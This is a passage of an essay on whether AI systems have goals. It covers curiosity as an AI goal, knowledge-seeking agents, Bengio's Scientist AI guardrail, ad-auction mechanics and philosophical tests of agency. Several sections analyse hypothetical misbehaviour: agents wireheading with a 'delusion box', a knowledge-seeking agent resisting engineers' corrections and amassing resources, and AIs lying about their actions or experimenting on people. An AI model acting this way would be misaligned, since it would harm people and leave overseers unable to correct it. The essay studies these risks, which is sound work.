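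The defender can fairly reply that a simulation contains only what the AI has put into it, so the AI can't use it to find its own mistakes about people. Captives also behave differently from free people, and an AI that wanted to know how a civilisation develops would need to let one develop. But one undisturbed population would be enough for that, and the AI could experiment on everybody else.

Musk pointed out that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation and that he would emphasise this to it. That adds a second value to curiosity. An AI that was curious and also cared about people might well be safe, but its safety would come from the caring, and the developers would still have to work out how to give an AI the right values,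 which is the problem that curiosity was supposed to avoid.

### Would training produce this goal?

Alexander imagines that xAI rewards an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. It explores the Guatemalan jungle and finds lost Mayan cities, it sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and it passes every test of curiosity. Several different goals would produce this behaviour:

- The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, since an empty one is easy to know completely.
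- It might be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't yet exist. It could then stop people from having children, who would only make the world more complicated.
- It might seek complexity in the mathematical sense, by which random noise is more complex than a human being.

The AI may not value knowledge at all, since a capable mind can investigate without curiosity, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It site. Musk's post about Grok's goals describes what Grok's designers want. To find out whether Grok itself has learning as a goal, somebody would have to test it, for example by checking whether it gives up success at a task to get information it can't use.

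Musk's main reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast was that reality is the best verifier. A rocket with a design error blows up, so an AI trained on physical tests has to get its facts right. Patel objected that such an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. He also mentioned the Soviet and Nazi scientists who made real discoveries. Musk answered that they were stuck in systems they could not escape and did not necessarily believe in, but this doesn't answer the objection, because their accuracy did not stop others from using their work. Musk also wants tools that let engineers look inside an AI and trace a deceptive thought back to its origin in training. Such tools would be valuable whatever goal the engineers had chosen, so they are not a reason to choose curiosity.

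Musk also avoided explicit morality because he worried that teaching an AI to be good teaches it what the opposite would be, and that a small disturbance could flip it from one to the other. Alexander sees little evidence for this and notes that a curious AI could also flip, into one that prefers dull moon dust to interesting cities. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and could also order it to stop if it began to experiment on people. If the owner makes curiosity the final goal from the start, it may be impossible to change later. Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the whole safety plan.

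### Agents that seek only knowledge

Alexander suspects that something very boring would score extremely well on most formal definitions of curiosity. Theorists had already been looking for a definition without that weakness. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent with no reward or teacher, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares such an agent with three others.

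The agent begins with a collection of possible worlds. Each is a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and produces observations, and each has a weight, which is the probability the agent gives it at the start. An observation that contradicts a program rules that world out. The agent's utility is then:

utility = −(total starting weight of the worlds that still fit every observation)

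The agent chooses its actions to make this as high as possible at one moment, a fixed number of steps ahead. This means it tries to rule out as much as it can by then.

Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, and the agent only has time to press one of two buttons once. Button A lights a lamp in four of the worlds and does nothing in the other four. Button B lights the lamp in all eight. If the agent presses A, four worlds remain possible whatever happens, and the utility is −0.5. If it presses B, all eight remain possible, and the utility is −1. The agent therefore presses A, and its utility is the same whether or not the lamp comes on.

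Ring and Orseau then gave their agents a "delusion box", meaning any device that lets an agent alter its own observations before they reach it. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward for ever. By their calculation, it does so at the latest when

P(the box exists) > 1 / (2 − r)

where r is the average reward that it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the agent turns to the box once it is two-thirds sure that there is one. An agent with a goal defined by its observations shows itself that it has reached the goal. One that seeks correct predictions feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

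The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing this way. If it sets the box to show a lit lamp, it will see a lit lamp in all eight worlds, so it can't rule any of them out. Orseau explained in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that the agent can't put new knowledge into its surroundings, because it already knows what it would be putting there. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, and they offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise describes the arguments for the other three agents as incomplete proofs.

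This first agent could fool itself in a different way, because it worked properly only in worlds without chance. Orseau told MIRI that it might stare at a detuned television forever, which is the noisy-television problem. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) presented a version that does not count noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts an agent that seeks surprising observations, which is why the 2013 version seeks information gain instead.

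So at least one definition of curiosity avoids Alexander's example of the AI that replaces people with noise. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that this definition also makes knowledge an objective quantity, once somebody has chosen the possible worlds and their starting weights. But that choice determines what the agent finds informative, and nothing in the formula ensures that it will find people informative. The agents are also idealised. Ring and Orseau don't assume that a computer could run theirs, and the tests of the 2013 version were toy experiments. Such a formula also doesn't give xAI a way to train a neural network to pursue it.

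### Why such an agent could still harm people

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for building an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. But behaving as intended doesn't make it harmless. Suppose button A also gives someone in the next room a painful electric shock. The utility of pressing A is still −0.5 and that of pressing B is still −1, because the formula doesn't include the person's pain, so the agent presses A. In one respect, the agent's resistance to delusion makes things worse for the people around it. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box needs the outside world only to keep itself safe, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent still needs it as a source of observations.

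It would also have a reason to resist correction. In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite an agent's code. The reward-seeking agent then behaves just like an agent whose only task is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't, because it learns nothing merely by staying intact. But it must still prevent changes to its code to keep choosing actions intelligently, and engineers trying to repair it would be one source of these changes. It also has a motive to gather resources. Its formula counts only its knowledge at a distant moment, so it could spend the time before then acquiring energy, instruments and computing power, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect.

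### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without being an agent. One part is a world model that generates theories to explain data. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

If ad B's click rate is equally likely to be 2 or 10 per cent, a knowledge-seeking ad program shows ad B to find out which it is. A Scientist AI would just report the probabilities. If asked, it could also estimate how much another hundred showings would reveal, but people would decide whether to run them. Bengio and colleagues argue that people can design experiments from such probabilities, so scientific discovery doesn't require agents trained by reinforcement learning. They would also use the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's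 proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit people have set.

A system trained to predict well could in principle start to act on the world, because it is easier to predict events that one can influence. A published election forecast, for instance, can change how people vote and so help to make itself true. Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards:

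- They would fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the real world, so that influencing events could not improve its score.
- They would ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no effect on anything else. A forecast of the election would then leave out the forecast's own influence.
- A second copy of the system could check each answer and withhold it if releasing it would influence the world in ways that broke ethical guidelines.

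They also claim that the training objective has a single best solution, which is to give the correct probabilities. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, whereas they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more. However, any real network will only approximate the best solution. It might fall short because of harmless errors or because of some aim that training failed to remove, and knowing that a single best solution exists doesn't tell us which.

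A harder question is whether a Scientist AI would still lack agency in practice once people acted on its outputs. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when somebody always plays the move it rates highest. Similarly, if a laboratory always ran the experiment that a Scientist AI rated most informative, the laboratory and the system together would behave much like a knowledge-seeking agent. Whether anyone got hurt would depend on the people who chose the experiments. This is still better than an agent that chooses for itself, because those people can refuse to run an experiment.

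*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the guardrail, arguing that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI. It also argues that if the Scientist AI is as capable as the untrusted AI, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all. They might use it because it can carry out long tasks, which the Scientist AI, by design, can't. But developers may be reluctant to give up agents for the same reason. Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the proposal. The Scientist AI paper presents a research plan, so its safety claims concern a design rather than a finished system.

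## How does an ad-targeting system work, and what does it maximise?

In a real ad system, one part estimates how likely a visitor is to click each ad, and another part acts on the estimates. This is much like the chess program that rates moves while somebody always plays the top-rated one. The ad program in the earlier examples did both jobs itself and had no bids to consider. A real system also runs auctions and keeps advertisers within their budgets, and its engineers keep replacing the models inside it.

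### From page load to model update

A single request for an ad goes through eight steps:

1. A visitor opens a page or enters a search, and the page asks the system for an ad.
2. The system collects candidate ads, for example those whose advertisers chose keywords that match the search.
3. A model estimates the chance that this visitor will click each candidate, or buy something after seeing it.
4. The system sets a bid for each candidate, based on what the advertiser will pay and how fast it is spending its budget.
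5. An auction combines the bids with the estimates, picks a winner and sets the price.
6. The page shows the winning ad.
7. The system records whether the visitor clicks or buys.
8. The model adjusts its estimates to fit the new record.

Google's search ads already worked roughly like this when *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described them. Google's model made many billions of predictions a day. It was simple, with only a single layer, but it had billions of adjustable numbers.

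Meta's current model for ads on Facebook and Instagram, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), is far larger. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM has trillions of numbers in lookup tables and billions more in the network that processes them. GEM affects which ads visitors see indirectly, by passing on what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that pick the ads (Meta, 2025). That information can be out of date by the time it reaches a smaller model, so an extra component corrects it using the latest clicks and purchases.

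The system has to find and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, which limits what any of these models can do. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes splitting the work between two models. The first processes each user's history in advance, sometimes thousands of past actions, and stores a summary as a list of numbers. When a request arrives, a faster model combines the summary with fresh information about the user and the candidate ads. In March, Meta (2026) also announced a method for running ad models as large as language models on live requests.

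### How the auction ranks ads

Suppose two advertisers compete for one space and pay only for clicks. The auction multiplies each bid by the estimated click rate to get the value of showing the ad once:

| | Bid per click | Estimated click rate | Value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | $2.00 | 1% | $0.020 |
| Ad B | $0.50 | 5% | $0.025 |
| Ad A after more feedback | $2.00 | 1.4% | $0.028 |

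At first B wins, although A's bid is four times as high. Under one common pricing rule, B's advertiser would then pay just enough per click to match A, or $0.020 / 0.05 = $0.40. If A later draws more clicks than expected and its estimate rises to 1.4 per cent, A wins, because the two values are equal at 1.25 per cent.

The system now shows A, which draws a click from this visitor about once in 71 showings, instead of B, which draws one once in 20. It maximises the expected value of the bids, one request at a time, so it doesn't necessarily maximise clicks, even though it runs entirely on click estimates. The formula also doesn't include the effect of today's ad on the visitor's later visits.

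Meta's version uses more inputs. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, Facebook calculates an "effective bid" from the advertiser's bid, its bidding strategy and the chance of getting the result the advertiser chose, such as a click, a video view, a purchase or an app installation. If the advertiser chose installations, Facebook looks for people who are likely to install the app. Two shops could submit the same ad with the same bid and reach different people because one asked for clicks and the other for purchases. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports that a score for the ad's quality and relevance also counts, so with a high enough score B could win again.

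### What the predictor's training rewards

The model that estimates clicks has a different objective from the auction. In Google's 2013 system, each fact about a request, such as a word in the search or in the ad, had a weight. The model added up the weights of the facts that applied, giving a sum s, and turned it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Once the result was known, each of those weights changed by

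change = step size × (result − p)

where the result is 1 for a click and 0 for none. (This leaves out some refinements that kept the model small.) If the estimate is 5 per cent, a click raises the weights by 0.95 of a step and a showing without a click lowers them by 0.05. Over 100 showings with five clicks, the rises and falls both come to 4.75 steps and cancel out. Training therefore pulls the estimate towards the true click rate. It doesn't reward the model for getting more clicks.

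Clicks tend to make the predictor's score worse. The score is a loss, so lower is better, and each showing adds −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to what happened. A perfect model of an ad with a 5 per cent click rate has an average loss of about 0.20 per showing. For an ad with a 0.1 per cent click rate, the average is about 0.008, because the model can assign a probability close to 1 to no click. If the predictor picked the ads to improve its own score, it would fill the page with ads that almost everyone ignores. It doesn't do this, because the auction picks the ads.

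McMahan and colleagues gave each weight its own step size, which shrank as evidence about that weight accumulated. They explained this with the example of estimating how often each of ten coins lands heads, when some are tossed much more often than others. The estimate for a well-tested coin needs only small corrections, but the estimate for a new one should still change a lot after each toss. Separate step sizes cut one measure of ranking error by 11.2 per cent, and the team considered a 1 per cent cut large.

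The auction relies on these estimates being right on average, but its results also affect which estimates get corrected. An ad whose estimate is too high wins more auctions, and the extra data soon lowers the estimate, while an ad whose estimate is too low loses auctions and collects less data, so the error can last. Google added a separate layer that adjusted predicted click rates to match observed ones. McMahan and colleagues warned that, because of this feedback loop, they could not guarantee the effect of the correction without strong extra assumptions.

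### Trying ads with little data

To find the underestimated ads, the system sometimes has to show ads it knows little about. McMahan and colleagues derived an uncertainty score from the same counts that set the step sizes, and calculating the score took about as much computing as the prediction. They noted that such a score can help balance the need for data on new ads against the benefit of showing ads already known to be good.

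*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) tested a method from the 1930s for doing this. For each ad, the program draws a random click rate from its current range of plausible rates, with likelier rates having a higher chance of being drawn. It then shows the ad with the highest draw.

Suppose an established ad has a click rate of almost exactly 3 per cent. A new ad has an estimate of 2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the two bids are equal and the plausible rates follow a bell curve, the new ad gets the higher draw about one time in four. After several hundred showings, the standard deviation might fall to 0.5 points. If the estimate is still 2 per cent, the new ad gets the higher draw about one time in 44. The program explores less as its uncertainty falls, unlike under the fixed rule for random picks. But the method ignores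 how many showings are left, so the program would still try the new ad occasionally on the last day of a campaign.

Chapelle and Li, who worked at Yahoo, compared several methods on real page visits and 66,373 real ads. They simulated the clicks, because real records cover only the ads that a page showed. Each hour for four days, the program chose ads for about 13,000 visits and then updated its model. The regret, or shortfall against the best possible choices, was as follows:

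| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling (best setting) | 3.72% |
| Highest optimistic estimate (best setting) | 4.14% |
| Random ad on 1% of visits, otherwise highest estimate | 4.98% |
| Always the highest estimate | 5.00% |
| Always a random ad | 31.95% |

Deliberate exploration helped only slightly. Chapelle and Li suggest that the program with no exploration rule did well because the changing mix of visits made it try different ads anyway. Picking ads at random hardly helped, because an average ad was so much worse than a good one that the losses from the trials roughly cancelled the gains.

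Exploring is also harder when feedback arrives late. Chapelle and Li tested this in another simulation, with ten items to choose from. When feedback came every 1,000 steps instead of immediately, regret rose from 24,145 to 226,220 for the method that always picks the highest optimistic estimate, and from 9,105 to 59,256 for Thompson sampling. Between updates, the first method keeps making the same choice, even if it is a bad one, while Thompson sampling's random draws spread the showings over several items.

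### Keeping to a budget

Advertisers usually set a budget, and an ad that wins every auction in the morning may use it up before the evening. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* describes the default remedy, in which the system enters the ad in every relevant auction and adjusts its bid during the day to keep spending smooth.

Suppose ad B has a $100 budget to spend evenly over the day. By 6 a.m. it should have spent $25, but it has spent $40. At that rate the money would run out at 3 p.m. A simple controller could multiply B's bid by 25/40, lowering it from $0.50 to about $0.31. B's value per showing then falls to about $0.016, and A wins with its unchanged value of $0.020, although neither click estimate has changed. If B's spending falls behind the plan, the controller raises the bid again.

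Like the thermostat, this controller uses feedback without learning, because the same gap between spending and plan always produces the same correction. A platform can give the controller additional targets. With Meta's "cost cap", for example, the advertiser sets a figure and Meta tries to keep the cost of each result near it, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Three levels that adapt

People who ask whether "the ad system" learns or has a goal may mean any of three levels. The predictor estimates clicks and purchases. The serving loop picks the ads and sets the bids. In the slower selection loop, engineers retrain, tune and replace the models.

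| Level | What adapts | Signal | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The weights behind its estimates | The gap between each estimate and what the visitor did | Minutes to hours |
| Serving loop: choosing ads | Which ad wins a request | Current bids, estimates and uncertainty | Milliseconds |
| Serving loop: controlling budgets | The size of each advertiser's bids | Spending compared with the plan | Hours |
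| Selection loop | The models, inputs and settings in use | Accuracy on recorded data, then results on live traffic | Weeks to months |

At Google in 2013, the selection loop covered hundreds of models that used thousands of kinds of input. Engineers compared many variants of a model on recorded data, because this took few resources, and tried some on a portion of live traffic. Each variant predicted the newest clicks before training on them, which kept the comparison fair. The engineers also broke the results down by country and search topic, since a small overall gain could hide losses in some countries or topics.

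Meta measures success partly by conversions, which are purchases and other results that advertisers want. By Meta's own figures, GEM increased conversions by 5 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026, the company attributed cumulative gains of 6 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent on Facebook to its newer models for reading user histories, together with other improvements.

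The predictor therefore does equally well by correctly predicting a click or the absence of one, whereas the selection loop favours models that bring more clicks or purchases. A new model could bring more by making better estimates, but the loop would equally favour a model that increased clicks or purchases in any other way. That includes changing the users themselves, a possibility that researchers have tested in simulations.

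### What the company wants

The people who own and pay for the system have aims that are not part of the software. In a conference talk about their system, McMahan and colleagues pointed out that a search engine earns money only when someone clicks an ad, which they thought aligned its interests with those of others. Meta describes its purpose as business value for advertisers, and says GEM serves the objectives of users and advertisers jointly.

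The software can work towards something other than what earns the company money. In one of Meta's examples, an advertiser asks for app installations but pays each time the ad is shown. The system looks for people likely to install the app, although Meta gets paid whether they do or not. Meta still has a reason to want installations, since advertisers who get none will probably stop buying ads. The managers and engineers who chose the auction formula had that reason in mind, but the formula itself doesn't have to represent it.

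The difference would become visible if the formula stopped serving the company. Suppose ads with high bids and high click rates began to drive users away. The auction would keep showing them, because bid times click rate would still be high, until somebody at the company noticed and changed the formula, perhaps by giving more weight to quality. The auction would then rank ads by the new formula just as reliably. The company's wish to keep its users would explain the change, but it would reveal little about what the software aims at.

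### Where reinforcement learning comes in

Reinforcement learning over a long horizon could account for users' later visits, as in the earlier example of the shoe ad that drove people away. The published accounts of these ad systems mostly describe something simpler. Google's 2013 model learned from individual clicks and non-clicks. Chapelle and Li treated ad choice as a bandit problem. Meta describes GEM's tasks as predicting clicks and conversions, and mentions "long-term value" among its plans for the model. Budget pacing covers a whole day, but it works by comparing spending with a plan, which isn't reinforcement learning.

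Companies keep many of their methods secret, so some ad platforms may still train over long horizons. Video recommendation provides a clearer example. In 2019, Google researchers described a recommender in use on YouTube that they had trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE. Its objective counted rewards from later in a user's activity as well as the immediate reward.

Meta has used reinforcement learning to write ads, which is a different job from targeting them. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They started with past ads for which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture and audience. They trained a second model on pairs of these texts to give a higher score to the one that had drawn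 more clicks. AdLlama then wrote ads, and training reinforced the kinds of text that scored well. Penalties discouraged it from writing at length or moving too far from its earlier style.

The field test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 versions of their ads. The researchers randomly assigned each advertiser either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate selected examples. Click rates were about 3.3 per cent with AdLlama and 3.1 per cent with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent. The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent for that increase, so the test is decent evidence that AdLlama helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

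Some of the extra clicks could have come from giving Meta's delivery system more ads to choose from, rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more versions of their ads, and the system favours the versions that perform best.

Jiang and colleagues say that the true goal is purchases, but they trained AdLlama on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Its training objective therefore stands in for its designers' purpose. Its horizon is also short. The reward covers one piece of text, the training used a fixed set of past results, and an advertiser must approve each version before anyone sees it. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's own ads back into further rounds of training. The model could then follow new trends and try kinds of text that no advertiser had used.

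## Does an ad-targeting system have a goal by the tests of philosophers and psychologists?

People who agree on exactly how an ad system works can still disagree about whether it has a goal, because they mean different things by "goal". Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several tests. These are hard to apply to ad systems because the parts differ so much, and a part that passes one test may fail another. The predictor estimates clicks, the serving loop picks ads and sets bids, and in the selection loop engineers retrain and replace the models.

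### Behaviour corrected by feedback

One early test came from wartime research. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only how a machine and its surroundings affect each other, not what the machine is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the machine stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they also gave a stricter notion, behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the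 machine continually corrects what it does according to its remaining distance from the goal.

A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't lead to any final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target does have a purpose of its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues supported treating machines and people alike by comparing a machine that overcorrects with a patient whose cerebellum is diseased. The machine swings further and further to either side of its target. When the patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

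The budget controller is the part of an ad system most like the torpedo. It keeps adjusting an ad's bid until spending is back on plan. If it corrected too strongly, spending would swing back and forth like the patient's hand. The predictor also passes the test, because it uses the gap between each estimate and the result to adjust its weights in the direction that shrinks the gap.

Choosing ads fits less well, because the auction picks the ad with the highest expected value, and "as high as possible" is not a final condition that it can approach and reach. The auction is more like a snake striking at a frog, since the snake gets no feedback from the frog once the strike has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues are not quite consistent about such cases, because they write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback but also classify the snake's strike as purposeful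 behaviour without feedback. The selection loop also lacks a final condition unless the company sets a definite target, such as 5 per cent more purchases.

The usual objection is that this test is too easy to pass. A thermostat passes, and so does the float that stops a cistern from overflowing. Knowing that an ad system passes therefore doesn't help us much to predict what it would do if somebody blocked its usual way of reaching the goal. The strict version also excludes some clear cases of purpose. A man searching his house for a ring he lost at the beach has a goal, even though no signal from the ring guides him.

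### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system really has goals if people can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has goals and will act sensibly to achieve them. He called this taking the "intentional stance". Few people could predict a chess program's next move by following the electricity through its circuits, but they do much better by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will make a good move. Dennett (1974) pointed out that economics depends on such assumptions. The law of supply and demand, whose reliability would otherwise baffle us, holds because people know what they want and try to buy it as cheaply as they can.

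The serving loop does well on this test. In the earlier auction, ad A has the higher bid and takes over from ad B once A's estimated click rate rises a little. Someone who treats the system as wanting the highest expected payment will predict this switch. Someone who treats it as wanting clicks will not, because B would still bring more than three times as many. The test can therefore help identify which goal a system has, as well as whether it has one.

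It is more doubtful that the predictor has a goal. An observer who assumes that it wants accurate estimates will correctly predict that an estimate will rise after a run of clicks. But the observer should also expect the predictor to give popular ads low estimates so that they lose the auction to ads that almost nobody clicks, which are easier to predict and would improve its score. Its training doesn't reward this, and so gives no reason to expect it. An observer who assumes that the selection loop wants more purchases can predict which models survive. Assuming that the managers want more purchases leads to the same prediction, and also to the prediction that they will change the measure of success if it stops serving them.

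Predicting what a system does in familiar situations is a weak test of whether it has a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. The essay suggests that a system is goal-directed if assuming a goal lets us predict its behaviour in new circumstances. One could similarly replace the ad auction with a list of last week's searches and the ads that won them. If an advertiser then doubled its bid, the auction would show its ads more often, but the list would not change. The auction therefore passes this harder test, at least for changes its formula covers.

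In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett observes that chemical explanations use wider and deeper principles than explanations by beliefs and desires, and can in theory be more precise. An engineer who can calculate an ad auction's exact result may likewise see no need to mention what the system wants. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* raises the related worry that goals are only a way to explain what we don't understand, as when people explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods until they learned how weather works. If so, the same ad system could have a goal for an advertiser who doesn't know how it works, but not for the engineer who does.

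Dennett's example from economics suggests a reply. Somebody who knew the chemistry of every shopper's brain, but not that shoppers want to save money, could predict each purchase and still miss why the law of supply and demand holds in so many different markets. Ad auctions built in different ways also respond alike to a higher bid, and the description "they all favour the highest expected payment" captures what they have in common. This is a good reason to keep using the description, but Dennett's critics remain unpersuaded that it shows the goal is real rather than only that the description is convenient.

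### Learning that puts an indicator in charge

Fred Dretske wanted a test that depended on what happens inside the system. For him, an action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions roughly as follows:

1. The system has an internal state that occurs together with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
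3. It learns this partly because the state occurs together with that feature.

When a bird is learning to eat red pellets, its visual system enters a certain state when it sees them. It pecks at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state indicates red pellets, so Dretske says the state has come to represent them. The bird pecks because it "thinks" there are red pellets there. A thermostat's internal state also indicates that the room is cold, but the manufacturer connected that state to the heating. Dretske's example from nature is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must track the season, but the plant didn't learn this response.

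An ad predictor resembles the bird. It has an internal state that indicates the word "flowers" in a search. Because people who typed that word often clicked on the florist's ad, learning strengthened the link between this state and a high estimate for the florist. The serving loop's choice of ads also passes because these learned links help determine which ad wins, even though engineers wrote the formula for combining estimates with bids. The budget controller did very well on the feedback test but fails this one because it doesn't learn. The selection loop also fails if engineers fixed the rule "keep the model with better results" in advance, unless one counts what the engineers learn.

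Dretske would probably have rejected the first of these verdicts. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks in an earlier book.

Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or design could make the same one. Suppose an engineer typed the ad predictor's learned weights into a second program. The two programs would give the same estimates, but only the one that learned its weights would meet Dretske's condition. Butlin answers that without the learning condition, thermostats and scarlet gilias would count as agents, an answer he calls simple but unsatisfying. He adds that agents may need some independence from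 what their designers knew. This reply is more promising because a program that learns can find customers the engineer had never thought of, but it doesn't fully justify treating two identical programs differently once the learning is over. Butlin grants Dretske the condition and concentrates on a different problem.

### Outputs chosen for what they lead to

Butlin raises AlexNet as a problem for Dretske's conditions. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some internal pattern came to indicate pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because it indicated pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin compares the network to a heart, which has the function of pumping blood without being an agent.

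On his account, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if it selects outputs in response to inputs through a process that includes learning and is "sensitive to instrumental value". Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and the process must function to bring about a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

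Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how a simple rule can meet this condition. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the following error:

error = R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In the earlier example of returning visitors, the shoe ad had a click rate of 5 per cent but lost one visitor in ten, while the florist's ad had a rate of 4 per cent and lost nobody. If γ is 0.9 and the learner currently values each ad at 0.4 clicks, the average error for the florist's ad is 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so its value does not change. For the shoe ad, only nine visitors in ten come back, so the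 average error is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.026. The value of the shoe ad falls, and the learner comes to choose the florist's ad because of what happens on later visits.

An ad predictor's learning rule compares each estimate with the click or non-click that followed and has no term for the next situation, so by Butlin's test the predictor is not an agent. Its weights have a function, because training kept those that gave accurate estimates. Butlin thinks goals require more than a function and belong to whole systems, which are what interact with their surroundings over time.

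He concludes that reinforcement learners are agents and supervised learners are not. Bandit systems generally aren't agents either, because their choices have no effect on the situation they face next that they could exploit. An ad-serving loop that treats ad choice as a bandit problem therefore fails his test. YouTube's recommender passes if its training counted rewards from later in a user's activity, as Google's researchers described.

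The verdict on bandits is open to challenge. An ad program that shows an unfamiliar ad 500 times to estimate its click rate gives up clicks now for more clicks later, which looks like choosing an output for its consequences. Butlin could reply that the trial changes only the program's estimates, not which visitors arrive. Also, the program usually explores because an engineer wrote a rule that makes it do so. A program that had learned to explore, because exploring early brought more clicks by the end of a campaign, would be a stronger candidate for having a goal.

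Software that writes ads may have a better claim to having a goal than software that targets them. Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word of existing texts are not agents, because their outputs don't affect their inputs during training. Meta's AdLlama began with such training, but it was then trained by reinforcement learning, using scores for the texts it wrote. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. AdLlama could therefore learn to open with a question because of what the question lets it write afterwards. That arguably makes it a minimal agent for as long as it takes to write one ad, with a high score as its goal.

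Butlin starts from the standard usage, in which researchers call reinforcement learners "agents" and image classifiers "models", but his argument concerns how the learning rules work and would still hold if the names changed. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that this use of "agent" goes back at least to 1995, before deep learning, so it is no evidence that reinforcement learning produces anything like an agent's thinking.

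### Frozen, copied and retrained systems

Engineers often train a system by reinforcement learning and then turn its learning off. Butlin holds that the system is still an agent, because its outputs still result from a process of the right kind. He also holds that such systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

Supervised learning can train a second network to do what a reinforcement learner does in each situation. Butlin says that this copy, unlike the original, isn't an agent, because the process that shaped it only matched outputs to inputs and was never sensitive to the outputs' consequences. He accepts that, for the same reason, an exact replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

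Butlin's distinction is strange from a user's point of view. If YouTube froze its recommender and replaced it with a perfect copy, users would get the same videos, but the system recommending them would no longer be an agent. The distinction concerns why the outputs occur. It would start to matter for behaviour if both systems kept learning by their original methods, because only the first could learn new ways in which recommendations affect users' later choices.

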